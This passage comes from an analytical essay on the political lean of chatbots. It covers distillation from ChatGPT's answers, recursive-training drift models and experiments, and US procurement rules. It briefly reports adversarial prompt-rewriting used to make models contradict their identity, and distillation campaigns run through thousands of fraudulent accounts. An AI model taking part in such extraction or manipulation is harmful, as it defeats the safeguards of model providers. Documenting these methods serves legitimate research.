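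He also cites evidence that left-leaning people score higher on openness and reflective thinking in psychological studies, and that left-led governments tend to have lower inequality and better public health. He concludes that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment itself.

Part of this argument is hard to dispute. A model that refuses to call a vaccine useless will disagree with some political movements, and giving false claims equal weight to hide that disagreement would make the model dishonest. But the argument also has to cover taxes, welfare, immigration and the death penalty, the main subjects of the tests in which chatbots lean left. On these, informed people disagree about which harms matter most, and a commitment to avoid harm doesn't determine whether a tax cut or a spending cut does more of it. Fulay and colleagues' truth-trained models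 even favored the right-leaning side on two of these subjects.

Hagendorff's own account of the guidelines also weakens the word "must." He writes that a right-wing alignment could stress community, authority and sacredness, but that current discussions of alignment don't consider it. If so, the lean follows from what companies chose to write down. An opponent of abortion could define harmlessness to cover the fetus, and the resulting model would be harmless by that definition and conservative on abortion.

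The evidence about voters and governments adds little. Openness is more common among left-leaning people, but a model trained to be open-minded won't necessarily acquire their view of rent control.

Existing chatbots also cast doubt on the claim. Google trains its models to be safe and accurate, yet American readers rated them close to neutral, and the Washington Post's test found them mostly balanced. Harrison reports that a small change to the prompt led many models to take a more neutral stance, which users trusted more. When Brookings gave chatbots political quizzes, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. None of this required the models to spread misinformation or hate speech.

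Rozado's fine-tuned models, including the right-leaning one, are a less decisive objection to Hagendorff's argument. They show that a developer can place a model almost anywhere on the political spectrum, but Rozado tested their politics, not whether they remained harmless and honest. Hagendorff could reply that a right-wing model is possible but wouldn't be aligned.

He could also reply that a model that declines to answer has only hidden its values. *Value Drifts* offers some support for this, since the model trained on WildChat was mostly neutral about abortion but leaned progressive on gender equality. That result supports the claim that training for harmlessness tilts a model on issues where one side's position resembles what the rules forbid, which is narrower than his claim.

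Hagendorff concludes that post-training introduces the lean, citing studies that find little of it in base models, while Meta attributes it to training data from the internet. Olmo 3's base model leans in the same directions as its tuned versions but more weakly, which fits neither account completely. Pretraining probably gives a model a mild lean that questionnaires measure badly, and later training can strengthen it, hide it behind balanced answers, or do both on different topics.

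## How much of the shared lean comes from ChatGPT's outputs

Fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers can push a chatbot left, but so can web pages, human raters and rules about harm. Even if a model is known to copy ChatGPT's leanings, researchers can't tell how much of its lean this explains unless they know how the same model would have turned out without ChatGPT's answers.

### Copying as a counterfactual

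Suppose a developer fine-tunes two copies of a base model B. One copy learns from answers that ChatGPT wrote, and the other learns from the same number of answers to the same requests, all written by people. If L(B, D) is the lean of B after fine-tuning on data D, the effect of copying is

C = L(B, D_ChatGPT) − L(B, D_human)

In an invented example where negative scores are left-leaning, the base model scores 0, a version tuned on human answers scores −2, and a version tuned on ChatGPT's answers scores −3. Copying ChatGPT explains −3 − (−2) = −1, a third of the total shift. The rest comes from learning to answer questions and from the leanings of the people who wrote the human answers. A researcher who has only the base model and the ChatGPT-tuned version would attribute the whole shift of −3 to ChatGPT.

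The formula doesn't use the base model's score, which helps because base models' scores are so unreliable. If the base model's true lean were −1.5 and the questionnaire failed to detect it, the share of the shift due to copying would rise to two-thirds, but C would still be −1. C can also be positive. The WildChat data in *Value Drifts* mostly made models more neutral, so a copy tuned on it could end up nearer the center than one tuned on human answers.

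Most published comparisons don't include the human-tuned copy. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave questions from a large American election survey to the base and tuned versions of three models. On their scale for the 2022 survey, strong Democrats average −3.06 and strong Republicans about 4.2.

| Model | Developer | Shift after tuning, 2022 questions | Shift after tuning, 2024 questions |
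|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba, China | −3.4 | −3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta, United States | −1.0 | −1.6 |

On the 2022 questions, all three tuned models ended up near −2.75, close to strong Democrats, although their base models had started in different places. A shared teacher model would explain this, but so would similar post-training practices at the three companies. Part of the shift may also come from the tuned models answering more consistently, which makes an existing lean easier to detect. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the tuned models were as consistent as strong partisans.

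### Rozado's hypothesis and his objection to it

Rozado proposed the copying explanation for the 24 chatbots he tested. ChatGPT was the first chatbot to become widely popular, and other developers used it to write training data, so its preferences may have "percolated" into their models. But he wrote that it would be surprising if all 24 had trained on ChatGPT's text, or if that text had enough influence to determine every model's politics. He thought the lean might instead be an unintended result of the instructions that companies give their raters, or of cultural norms that a model extends to political questions.

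Rozado's objection works better against the claim that copying explains the lean of all 24 models than against the claim that it explains the lean of some. One of the models he tested, OpenHermes 2.5, was trained mostly on examples that GPT-4 wrote, according to its developer. Its results also suggest that models copy unevenly, because it didn't pick up GPT-4's reluctance to take sides, at least on questionnaires. GPT-4 often declined to take sides in Rozado's tests, but OpenHermes answered more than 99 percent of the time.

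### Models tuned on human answers

Several open models learned to hold a conversation from text that people wrote. Databricks, a software company, had its employees write about 15,000 examples for Dolly. Thousands of volunteers wrote the conversations for OpenAssistant. Meta made LIMA by fine-tuning LLaMA on 1,000 hand-picked examples, mostly from forums such as Stack Exchange.

Dolly and LIMA are the natural comparison for imitation models like Alpaca, but they differ from Alpaca in more than who wrote their training answers. Dolly was built on Pythia rather than LLaMA, Alpaca's base model. LIMA was trained on about a fiftieth as many examples as Alpaca, and its base model was roughly nine times as large. If Dolly scored nearer the center than Alpaca, the cause could be its base model or its human-written answers.

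Meta's Llama 2 chat models offer a better-tested case. According to their model card, Meta fine-tuned them on public instruction datasets and more than a million new human-annotated examples. The tuned version of Falcon 40B, by contrast, learned mostly from Baize, a set of conversations that ChatGPT held with itself. Faulborn and colleagues found that tuning moved both families to the left. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024) examined news articles written by models and found that Llama 2's chat version was among those that most clearly produced left-wing content, along with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral's chat model. The study suggests that tuned models take on the writing style of their tuning data.

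So a model can end up left-leaning after tuning that relied mainly on data from people. But the public datasets Meta used may have included some text by other models. Llama 2 and Falcon also have different base models, so the gap between them doesn't measure C.

### Models older than ChatGPT

ChatGPT is an example of the human-tuned copy in the formula, because OpenAI trained it with human-written examples and human ratings, and no earlier ChatGPT existed to supply training data. Researchers recorded clearly left-leaning answers from it soon after its release.

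In a survey comparison, Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's feedback-trained text-davinci-003, which came out just before ChatGPT, was already closest to liberal and well-educated Americans. They found no such shift in AI21's feedback-trained model, so human feedback can produce the lean but doesn't always do so. Before ChatGPT existed, Ethan Perez and colleagues also found that human feedback strengthened models' political views. The pretraining text that Ceron and colleagues examined leaned left as early as 2020.

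This evidence shows that a model can develop a lean without copying ChatGPT, but not how far left a particular open model would have ended up without ChatGPT's answers. A small laboratory that couldn't afford OpenAI's raters might have produced a model with a much weaker lean.

### Models that call themselves ChatGPT

Outsiders sometimes try to measure copying by looking for traces of the teacher, the most obvious being a model that gives the wrong name. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models and found that 7 misidentified themselves in some way. The Chinese company iFlytek's chatbot, Spark, had told users that OpenAI developed it. iFlytek denied copying and blamed ordinary datasets that happen to contain OpenAI links.

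The researchers compared outputs and found that models that misidentified themselves wrote differently from the models they claimed to be. They concluded that the confusion was hallucination, not replication. This rules out a company relabeling ChatGPT, but not a company training a model on some of ChatGPT's answers, because that model would also write differently from ChatGPT.

A model calling itself by another model's name is also weak evidence of deliberate copying. Google's Gemini Pro claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's chatbot, but Google had little reason to train on a weaker competitor's answers. Gemini more likely picked up the name from Chinese web pages full of Baidu's outputs.

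In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure distillation in two ways. They used an automated tool that kept rewriting its prompts until models contradicted their own identity, and they had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how closely each chatbot's answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content.

| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o |
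|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (tuned) | 3.63 |
| Doubao Pro (ByteDance) | 3.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.88 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (tuned) | 4.14 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 |
| An earlier version of GPT-4o | 4.24 |

The identity test gave a similar ranking, with Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek V3 rated the most suspicious. But it also flagged base models more often than tuned ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B claimed a false identity in 29 percent of attempts, and the tuned version in 8 percent. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that base models are more distilled. A simpler explanation is that base models haven't yet been trained to give their own names, so the test partly measures how thoroughly a developer has done that training. Qwen-Max also tended to call itself Claude, so the test found traces of models other than ChatGPT.

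Neither test measures politics, but the similarity scores can be compared with the survey results. Among the models in the table, tuned Llama 3.1 70B resembles GPT-4o least, and tuned Qwen 2.5 is among those that resemble it most. Yet Aldahoul and colleagues placed Llama 3.1 70B and the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 at almost the same point, near strong Democrats. If copying ChatGPT were the main source of the lean, Qwen should have ended up further left. This comparison covers only two models, of different sizes, and similar style may be weak evidence of similar stances.

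### Chinese models and Grok

Chinese chatbots look like the best evidence that models copied ChatGPT's lean. Their developers have no obvious reason to build a model that agrees with American Democrats, yet several of these chatbots score high on both of Lee and colleagues' tests. Qwen 2.5 also moved further left during tuning than the other two models Aldahoul and colleagues compared.

Chinese models do not lean left uniformly. When Aldahoul and colleagues told 43 models to answer as American voters, Zhipu's GLM 5 Turbo was among the most liberal, but it was among the most conservative when they told the models to vote as members of Congress. Chinese models also learn from left-leaning English web pages, which would give them some of the lean even without ChatGPT's outputs.

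ByteDance could serve as a comparison because its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). That fits Doubao's low scores, although Li, Zhuang and colleagues list an earlier ByteDance model that called itself GPT. If Doubao leans as far left on American questions as Qwen and DeepSeek do, copying probably adds little to the lean of Chinese models. Copying looks more important if Doubao sits near the center, though ByteDance also differs from its rivals in other ways.

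Grok once cited OpenAI's policy because its training data contained ChatGPT text, yet Aldahoul and colleagues found xAI's models the most conservative on average. So exposure to ChatGPT's answers doesn't determine a model's politics if its developer trains it in another direction. That exposure may still have moved Grok left of where it would otherwise be.

### Estimating the dose

Rozado's objection is partly about quantity, which can be measured in models with public training data. GPT-4.1's answers to WildChat requests alone make up 14 percent of the answers in Olmo 3 Instruct's supervised fine-tuning data. Chinese models wrote many of the others.

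Fine-tuned models roughly follow the mix of stances in their data, so a simple estimate treats the lean as a weighted average. Suppose answers from OpenAI's models make up a fraction *w* of the data. With the scores from the invented example, the model's lean would be

L = w · (−3) + (1 − w) · (−2) = −2 − w

For an imitation model that learned only from ChatGPT, *w* is 1, and copying accounts for 1 point of the 3-point shift. When *w* is 0.14, the lean is −2.14, and copying accounts for 0.14 points, or about 7 percent of the shift.

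However, the relevant figure is the share of political examples that OpenAI's models wrote. Ceron and colleagues labeled about 2.6 percent of a sample of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data as left- or right-leaning. At that rate, all 2.15 million requests would include about 57,000 such examples, though probably fewer, because the sample excluded mathematics and code. The 302,406 WildChat conversations could contain nearly all of these examples or very few. Politics comes up more often in real users' requests than in coding exercises, so OpenAI's models probably wrote more than 14 percent of the political examples. If they wrote half, copying would explain 0.5 points of 2.5, or 20 percent.

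The data is public, so researchers could label the political examples and count how many came from each source. That count would also help explain why the fine-tuning data leans further left than the pretraining data.

The weighted average is crude. A few strongly opinionated examples can affect a model more than many mild ones, and a model trained on refusals may keep a lean that its answers don't show. The average also treats all the other answers as human-written, but many of the answers Olmo 3 was trained on came from Chinese models that may have learned from ChatGPT.

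### The distillation disputes of 2026

In 2026, American companies accused Chinese ones of copying on a far larger scale. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and had found new ways to hide it. Later that month, Anthropic accused three companies in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

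| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic believes it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive queries |

None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of model distillation in a joint advisory. Anthropic then attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The article notes that such figures don't measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese models.

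In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

China's commerce ministry rejected the American claims twice. After Kimi K3's release, it said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET). In September, it called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Distillation does go in both directions, since the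 American model Olmo 3 learned from DeepSeek and Qwen, but this doesn't show whether Moonshot or Alibaba copied Claude. Anthropic bases its claim on account records that outsiders can't inspect, such as metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Even if all the accusations are true, we could infer little about political lean from them. The companies apparently wanted skills, and most of the prompts that Anthropic describes concerned code and reasoning. A lean would have to pass through answers without political content, and in experiments so far this happens only weakly between unrelated models. The teacher in Anthropic's account is also Claude, which gave one-sidedly left-leaning answers about half as often as OpenAI's model in the Washington Post's test.

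DeepSeek's requests are the partial exception. It had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and Chinese party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. That would affect which Chinese political topics DeepSeek's chatbot avoids, but not its view of American taxes. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria. A model trained on those grades could pick up some of Claude's preferences, as models trained on GPT-4's ratings may have picked up some of GPT-4's.

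The campaigns also seem to have started too late to explain the shared lean. The American agencies trace them back to at least late 2024, but Rozado's tests, which ended in January 2024, already included a left-leaning Qwen model. Any copying that shaped that model happened earlier and probably involved public datasets of ChatGPT's answers.

### The missing experiment

To measure C, researchers would have to fine-tune several base models on several sources of instruction data, with every combination represented. The lean of base model *i* after training on source *j* would then be

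L_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + e_ij

Here μ is the overall average, a_i is the effect of the base model, b_j is the effect of the source, and e_ij is whatever the two don't explain separately. The effect of copying is the difference between b for ChatGPT and b for human writers. If the a terms vary more than the b terms, pretraining matters more than the choice of source. If e is large, ChatGPT's answers affect some base models much more than others, and no single figure for copying will fit them all.

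*Value Drifts* covers part of this design, using four base models and two datasets, but both datasets came from OpenAI's models. The experiment also needs a dataset written by another company's model. If answers by Claude and ChatGPT moved student models equally far from the human-tuned copies, the cause would be something chatbots' answers have in common, not ChatGPT's particular politics.

A small version of the experiment would be cheap. Researchers could have ChatGPT and Claude answer Dolly's 15,000 requests and use the employees' original answers as a third source. Using the same requests for all three sources would remove the difference in topics that makes Alpaca and WildChat hard to compare. With four base models and three repetitions, the experiment would take 36 training runs, and fine-tuning Alpaca on more than three times as many examples cost less than $100. Researchers would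 also have to add political requests, because a general collection contains few of them.

The choice of human writers would matter as much as the choice of models. Suppose training on answers by software company employees produced a lean of −2, training on answers by a representative sample of Americans produced −0.5, and training on ChatGPT's answers produced −3. The effect of copying ChatGPT would then be −1 compared with the employees and −2.5 compared with the representative sample.

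## What happens to a lean over several generations of models

Some models learn from the outputs of models that were themselves trained on another model's outputs. Alpaca learned from an OpenAI model and then wrote some of the answers in UltraFeedback, and later open models learned from those answers. A lean passed down this way could fade or grow, depending on how much human writing each generation is trained on and whether each round of training pushes the models further in the same direction.

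### A simple formula

Suppose each generation learns from a mixture of fresh human writing and text by the previous generation. Let *x* be the lean of the current generation, with negative numbers for the left, and *h* the lean of the human writing. The synthetic share *s* is the fraction of training examples that earlier models wrote. The shift *b* is whatever each round adds to the model-written part, for example because raters prefer one side's answers. The next generation's lean is then

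x_next = (1 − s) · h + s · (x + b)

The formula is only an illustration, and it leaves out a great deal.

If human writing has no lean (h = 0), there is no added shift (b = 0) and half of the training data is synthetic, the lean halves with each generation because the human-written half of the data doesn't have it. A model with a lean of −4 would have a successor with a lean of −2, and the model after that would have a lean of −1.

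If each round adds a shift, the lean stops moving when x_next equals x, which happens at

x* = h + s · b / (1 − s)

The table shows the result for h = 0 and b = −1, starting from a model with no lean.

| Synthetic share | After 3 generations | After 10 generations | Final lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.75 | −1.7 | −2.8 | −3.0 |
| 0.9 | −2.4 | −5.9 | −9.0 |

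Partial copying therefore dilutes a lean unless something keeps adding to it. Even then, the lean levels off as long as each generation trains on some human writing. Chains with a high synthetic share take many generations to reach their final value. ChatGPT is four years old, so if a generation lasts about a year, today's chatbots are closer to the second column than to the last.

Fine-tuning data is sometimes mostly synthetic. A model wrote all the answers in Alpaca's fine-tuning data, and *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) cites a culture-specific model whose fine-tuning data was more than half synthetic.

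The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states the common view that "each round of the loop compounds the previous round." In the formula, this happens only if the shift is in the same direction as the lean and the lean hasn't yet reached its final value. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) uses a similar mixture of human and synthetic data and concludes that drift is unavoidable unless synthetic data perfectly mimics human data. It assumes that the human share falls over time, which in the formula keeps moving the final value further out.

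### Twenty generations of senators' tweets

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, ran real chains of this kind for 20 generations. They fine-tuned a base model on 8,000 human posts and had it write new ones, which they added to a growing pool along with fresh human posts. The next generation started from an untouched base model and trained on 4,000 posts drawn from the pool. For each generation, the team randomly picked one of four base models (a Llama, a Qwen, a SmolLM and a Falcon), each with 1 to 2 billion weights.

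The team studied politics using tweets that US senators posted in 2021. Llama 3.3 70B scored each tweet from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right). The team then built five human datasets, ranging from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing, and ran chains on each.

Chains of models that learned from strongly left-wing or strongly right-wing tweets ended up closer to the center than the tweets. Moderately left-wing data produced models further left than the data, and moderately right-wing data produced models on the left. Over the generations, neutral tweets became more common, extreme tweets on both sides became rarer, and the share of milder partisan tweets stayed about the same. Tweets with no political content increased only slightly, so the models were still writing about politics, but in blander terms.

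A constant shift can't produce this pattern, because it would push every chain the same way. The results fit better if the shift pulls each generation toward some preferred position *m*, and pulls harder the further away the model is. Setting b = k · (m − x), where *k* is the strength of the pull, gives a final lean of

x* = ((1 − s) · h + s · k · m) / ((1 − s) + s · k)

This is a weighted average of the human lean and the preferred position. With the invented values s = 0.9, k = 0.2 and m = −1, it reproduces every pattern in the experiment.

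| Lean of the human data | Final lean of the models | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −2.1 | Reduced |
| −0.5 | −0.8 | Amplified |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Reversed |
| 4 | 0.8 | Reduced |

When Kovač and colleagues excluded neutral tweets from the analysis, the balance point moved further left. They suggest that the models have two tendencies, one toward neutral text and one toward left-wing text. The first resembles WildChat's effect on the models in *Value Drifts*, although the models here had no chatbot-written refusals to copy.

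The team also ran four chains, each using the same base model in every generation. The chains differed little, though Falcon's leaned slightly more to the left and Llama's slightly less. A mild pull to the left therefore isn't specific to one company's base model, which fits the evidence that pretraining text leans left.

The share of synthetic data also mattered, at least for the quality and variety of the text. On ordinary tweets, chains with one-sixteenth synthetic data barely changed. The damage grew as the share rose to one half and then leveled off, whereas the formula with a constant shift predicts that damage grows fastest near a share of 1.

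When the researchers trained models on Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter text together, the properties of one site's data rarely affected what the models wrote in another site's style. Only 3 of the 21 statistically significant links crossed from one site to another. If the same holds for politics, what matters is how much of the political text is synthetic, which may be very different from the synthetic share of the whole dataset.

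These models were small and went through supervised fine-tuning only, and all the tweets came from American politicians. The judge was also a chatbot, Llama 3.3, and if it leans left, it may have scored mildly left-wing tweets as neutral.

### A chain that moved right

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, found drift in the opposite direction. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote its own version of every article by continuing the title and successive passages, and the next generation trained only on these synthetic versions. The team trained a classifier on other articles from the same collection to label the politics of each generation's output.

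Before fine-tuning, 46.8 percent of GPT-2's articles leaned right. Fine-tuning on balanced human articles raised this to 53.7 percent, and the share climbed to 67.6 percent by the sixth synthetic generation before leveling off. Centrist articles stayed at about 35 percent, so right-leaning articles mainly replaced left-leaning ones. In one article about Donald Trump, every generation replaced the original's "undocumented immigrant" with "illegal immigrants," and by the fourth generation the text mostly praised Trump's character.

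The direction of drift therefore depends on the model and the task. The text had also become largely incoherent by the tenth generation, which makes the classifier's later labels less meaningful. Researchers call this loss of quality in models trained on their own output *model collapse*.

The team then kept a random 10 percent of the real articles in every round. In the tenth generation, 41.9 percent of the output leaned right, less than after the first fine-tuning. From the first fine-tuning to the sixth generation, the right-leaning share rose by about 2.3 percentage points per generation. Under the formula, with that shift, 90 percent synthetic data and human data that is one-third right-leaning, the right-leaning share would have stayed near 54 percent. With no shift, it would have fallen to about 40 percent. The result is much closer to the second figure, so a small amount of human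 text seems to have removed most of the shift as well as diluting the lean.

In a second experiment, all the real articles came from centrist outlets. Even with 10 percent of these articles included in every round, the share of centrist output rose from 72.9 percent to 88.2 percent. Wang and colleagues count this as bias amplification because it continued even though the real articles had prevented model collapse. But the model was also moving toward its human data, which was entirely centrist. Human writing can dilute a lean only if it doesn't share that lean, and the large pretraining datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined all lean left.

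In the published version, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) add statistical simulations in which bias grows even without sampling error, the main cause of model collapse. Sampling error arises because a model's output is a finite sample that misses rare kinds of text, so the next generation isn't trained on them.

A later study of gender bias, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), shows that growth isn't guaranteed either. The researchers repeatedly trained a small Qwen model on professional biographies it had written. They measured the gap in how the model recognized men's and women's professions, where 0 means no difference. When the model completed the openings of real biographies, the gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. When it wrote new biographies after seeing three real examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5.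 The model's score on a general knowledge test fell in both cases, so the gap's return to near its starting value doesn't show that the model recovered.

### When people learn from the models too

The formula treats human writing as fixed, but people who use chatbots may adopt some of their views and then write the text that trains the next generation. Suppose people move a tenth of the way toward the models' lean in each generation. With s = 0.5, b = 0 and a starting lean of −4, the models and the people both settle at about −0.7 instead of 0. If each round also adds a shift of −1, both keep drifting left by about 0.08 per generation.

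Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study this loop in a mathematical model. One AI adviser learns from *N* − 1 people and gives each weight λ₁, and each person gives the adviser's view weight λ₂. Everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, it's enough for both weights to exceed 0.1. The cause is double counting. A person tells the adviser a belief, the adviser passes on a summary that includes it, and the person takes the summary for independent confirmation. The result applies most directly to questions with a correct answer, which many political questions lack.

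Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano playing people who consulted an authority, which was played by the same model. The authority read everyone's beliefs and sent back a summary. On all four topics, taken from a Reddit debate forum, opinion gathered near one end of the scale. For example, on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring, the average moved from about 0.5 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kovač and colleagues' tweets moved toward the center instead. One likely reason is that Qiu and colleagues told their simulated people how much to trust the authority and added no fresh human opinions to the loop.

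Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is preliminary. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what WildChat users typed. The trend in variety turned downward at each of the three switches to a newer GPT version that they could test. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers aren't certain why the drops occurred. Their measure covers only variety, so it can't show whether users moved left or right.

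### Models that give similar answers

Shared training data can also make models more alike, whatever happens to their average lean. If every developer draws on the same pool of human and synthetic text, the formula predicts that differences between the models' starting leans disappear in a single generation, leaving only differences in the shift each developer adds.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 25 models from competing companies to 100 open-ended requests, mostly adapted from WildChat. The researchers collected 50 answers to each request from every model, turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists. Answers from different models were on average 71 to 82 percent similar, depending on the pair. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o reached 81 percent, and their advertisements for phone cases shared phrases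 such as "Elevate your iPhone with our."

Jiang and colleagues say it is unclear why the models' outputs are similar, and suggest shared data and contamination from synthetic text as possible causes. Either could involve ChatGPT's answers. But the study didn't measure political leanings, and models that write similar advertisements can still disagree about taxes.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that Jiang and colleagues used too easy a comparison, because they compared their results with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20 to 32 percent of these pairs already exceeded the 80 percent similarity mark. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three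 times as often, so some of the similarity remains under the stricter comparison. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests, which would show how much of the similarity is unusual.

### Developers who retune each version

The biggest omission from the formula is that developers test each new model and can change its behavior before release. Suppose retuning moves a model a fraction *g* of the way toward a target lean *T*:

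x_next = (1 − g) · ((1 − s) · h + s · (x + b)) + g · T

With s = 0.9 and b = −1, the lean settles at −9 without retuning. If the developer moves each version 20 percent of the way to zero, it settles at about −2.6, or at about −0.2 if the move is 80 percent. Even a modest correction matters more than the synthetic share if the developer repeats it for every version.

xAI is the clearest example of a company retuning against the common lean. After tests showed Grok leaning left, Elon Musk said that xAI would shift it closer to political neutrality. The results are erratic. In Khetan and Khetan's role-played dilemmas, Grok's scores varied nearly four times as much as those of most other models. It was also the only one of the eight models to become more conservative as the conversations went on, by 8.4 points on a 200-point scale. With only 20 scenarios and such variable scores, that change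 could be chance. Gab's supposedly conservative Arya, which leaned left when the Washington Post tested it, also shows that stating a target is easier than reaching it.

The US government also set a target in July 2025, when President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires nonpartisan models and forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and didn't fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the model.

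The word "intentionally" matters for copied leanings because a developer that fine-tunes on ChatGPT's answers to make its model more useful doesn't intend to encode ChatGPT's politics. The order also requires models to be neutral, so an agency could still object to the result. But the order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as system prompts and evaluations.

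The procurement guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Office of Management and Budget, 2025), followed in December. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it.

| Information from the vendor | Status |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Agencies must request it |
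| Summary of the model, system or training data | Agencies must request it |
| User guides and a way to report biased answers | Agencies must request them |
| Results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired political prompts | Agencies may request them |
| System prompts and content filters | Agencies may request them |
| Training or development outside the United States | Agencies may request it |
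| Fine-tuning by a reseller | Agencies may request it |

No item on the list addresses whether another company's model wrote the training data. The requirements also don't cover models that agencies obtain under a free open-source license, though agencies should check these before use. Many imitation models are available under such licenses. Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

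The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, has since written its own contract clause. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to a draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns*). The final version took effect on October 19, 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon issued its own guidance that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

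These rules cover only what the government buys, and a company could sell agencies a different version from the one the public uses. Eleven months after the order, the public version of OpenAI's model still gave mostly one-sided left-leaning answers in the Washington Post's test.

### Old answers from a teacher that has changed

Retuning ChatGPT doesn't change the answers it has already given. Alpaca's examples date from March 2023, and WildChat's come from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI released between March 2023 and January 2024. A developer who fine-tunes on these examples today copies the stances those versions took, including their refusals.

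In the formula, a lean of −4 fades to −2 and then −1 when each generation learns from the one before it. But if half of every generation's data is the same old answers with a lean of −4, and the other half is neutral human writing, every generation has a lean of −2 because the developers keep adding the old answers back.

A model trained on ChatGPT's outputs can end up to the left or right of the current ChatGPT. In Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's test, GPT-4o was closer to the center on economics than GPT-3.5, and GPT-5 mini was further left than both. A model that had copied GPT-3.5's economic views exactly would have been to the left of GPT-4o in 2024 and to the right of GPT-5 mini a year later. Developers can avoid this by having a newer model answer the old training questions, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3.
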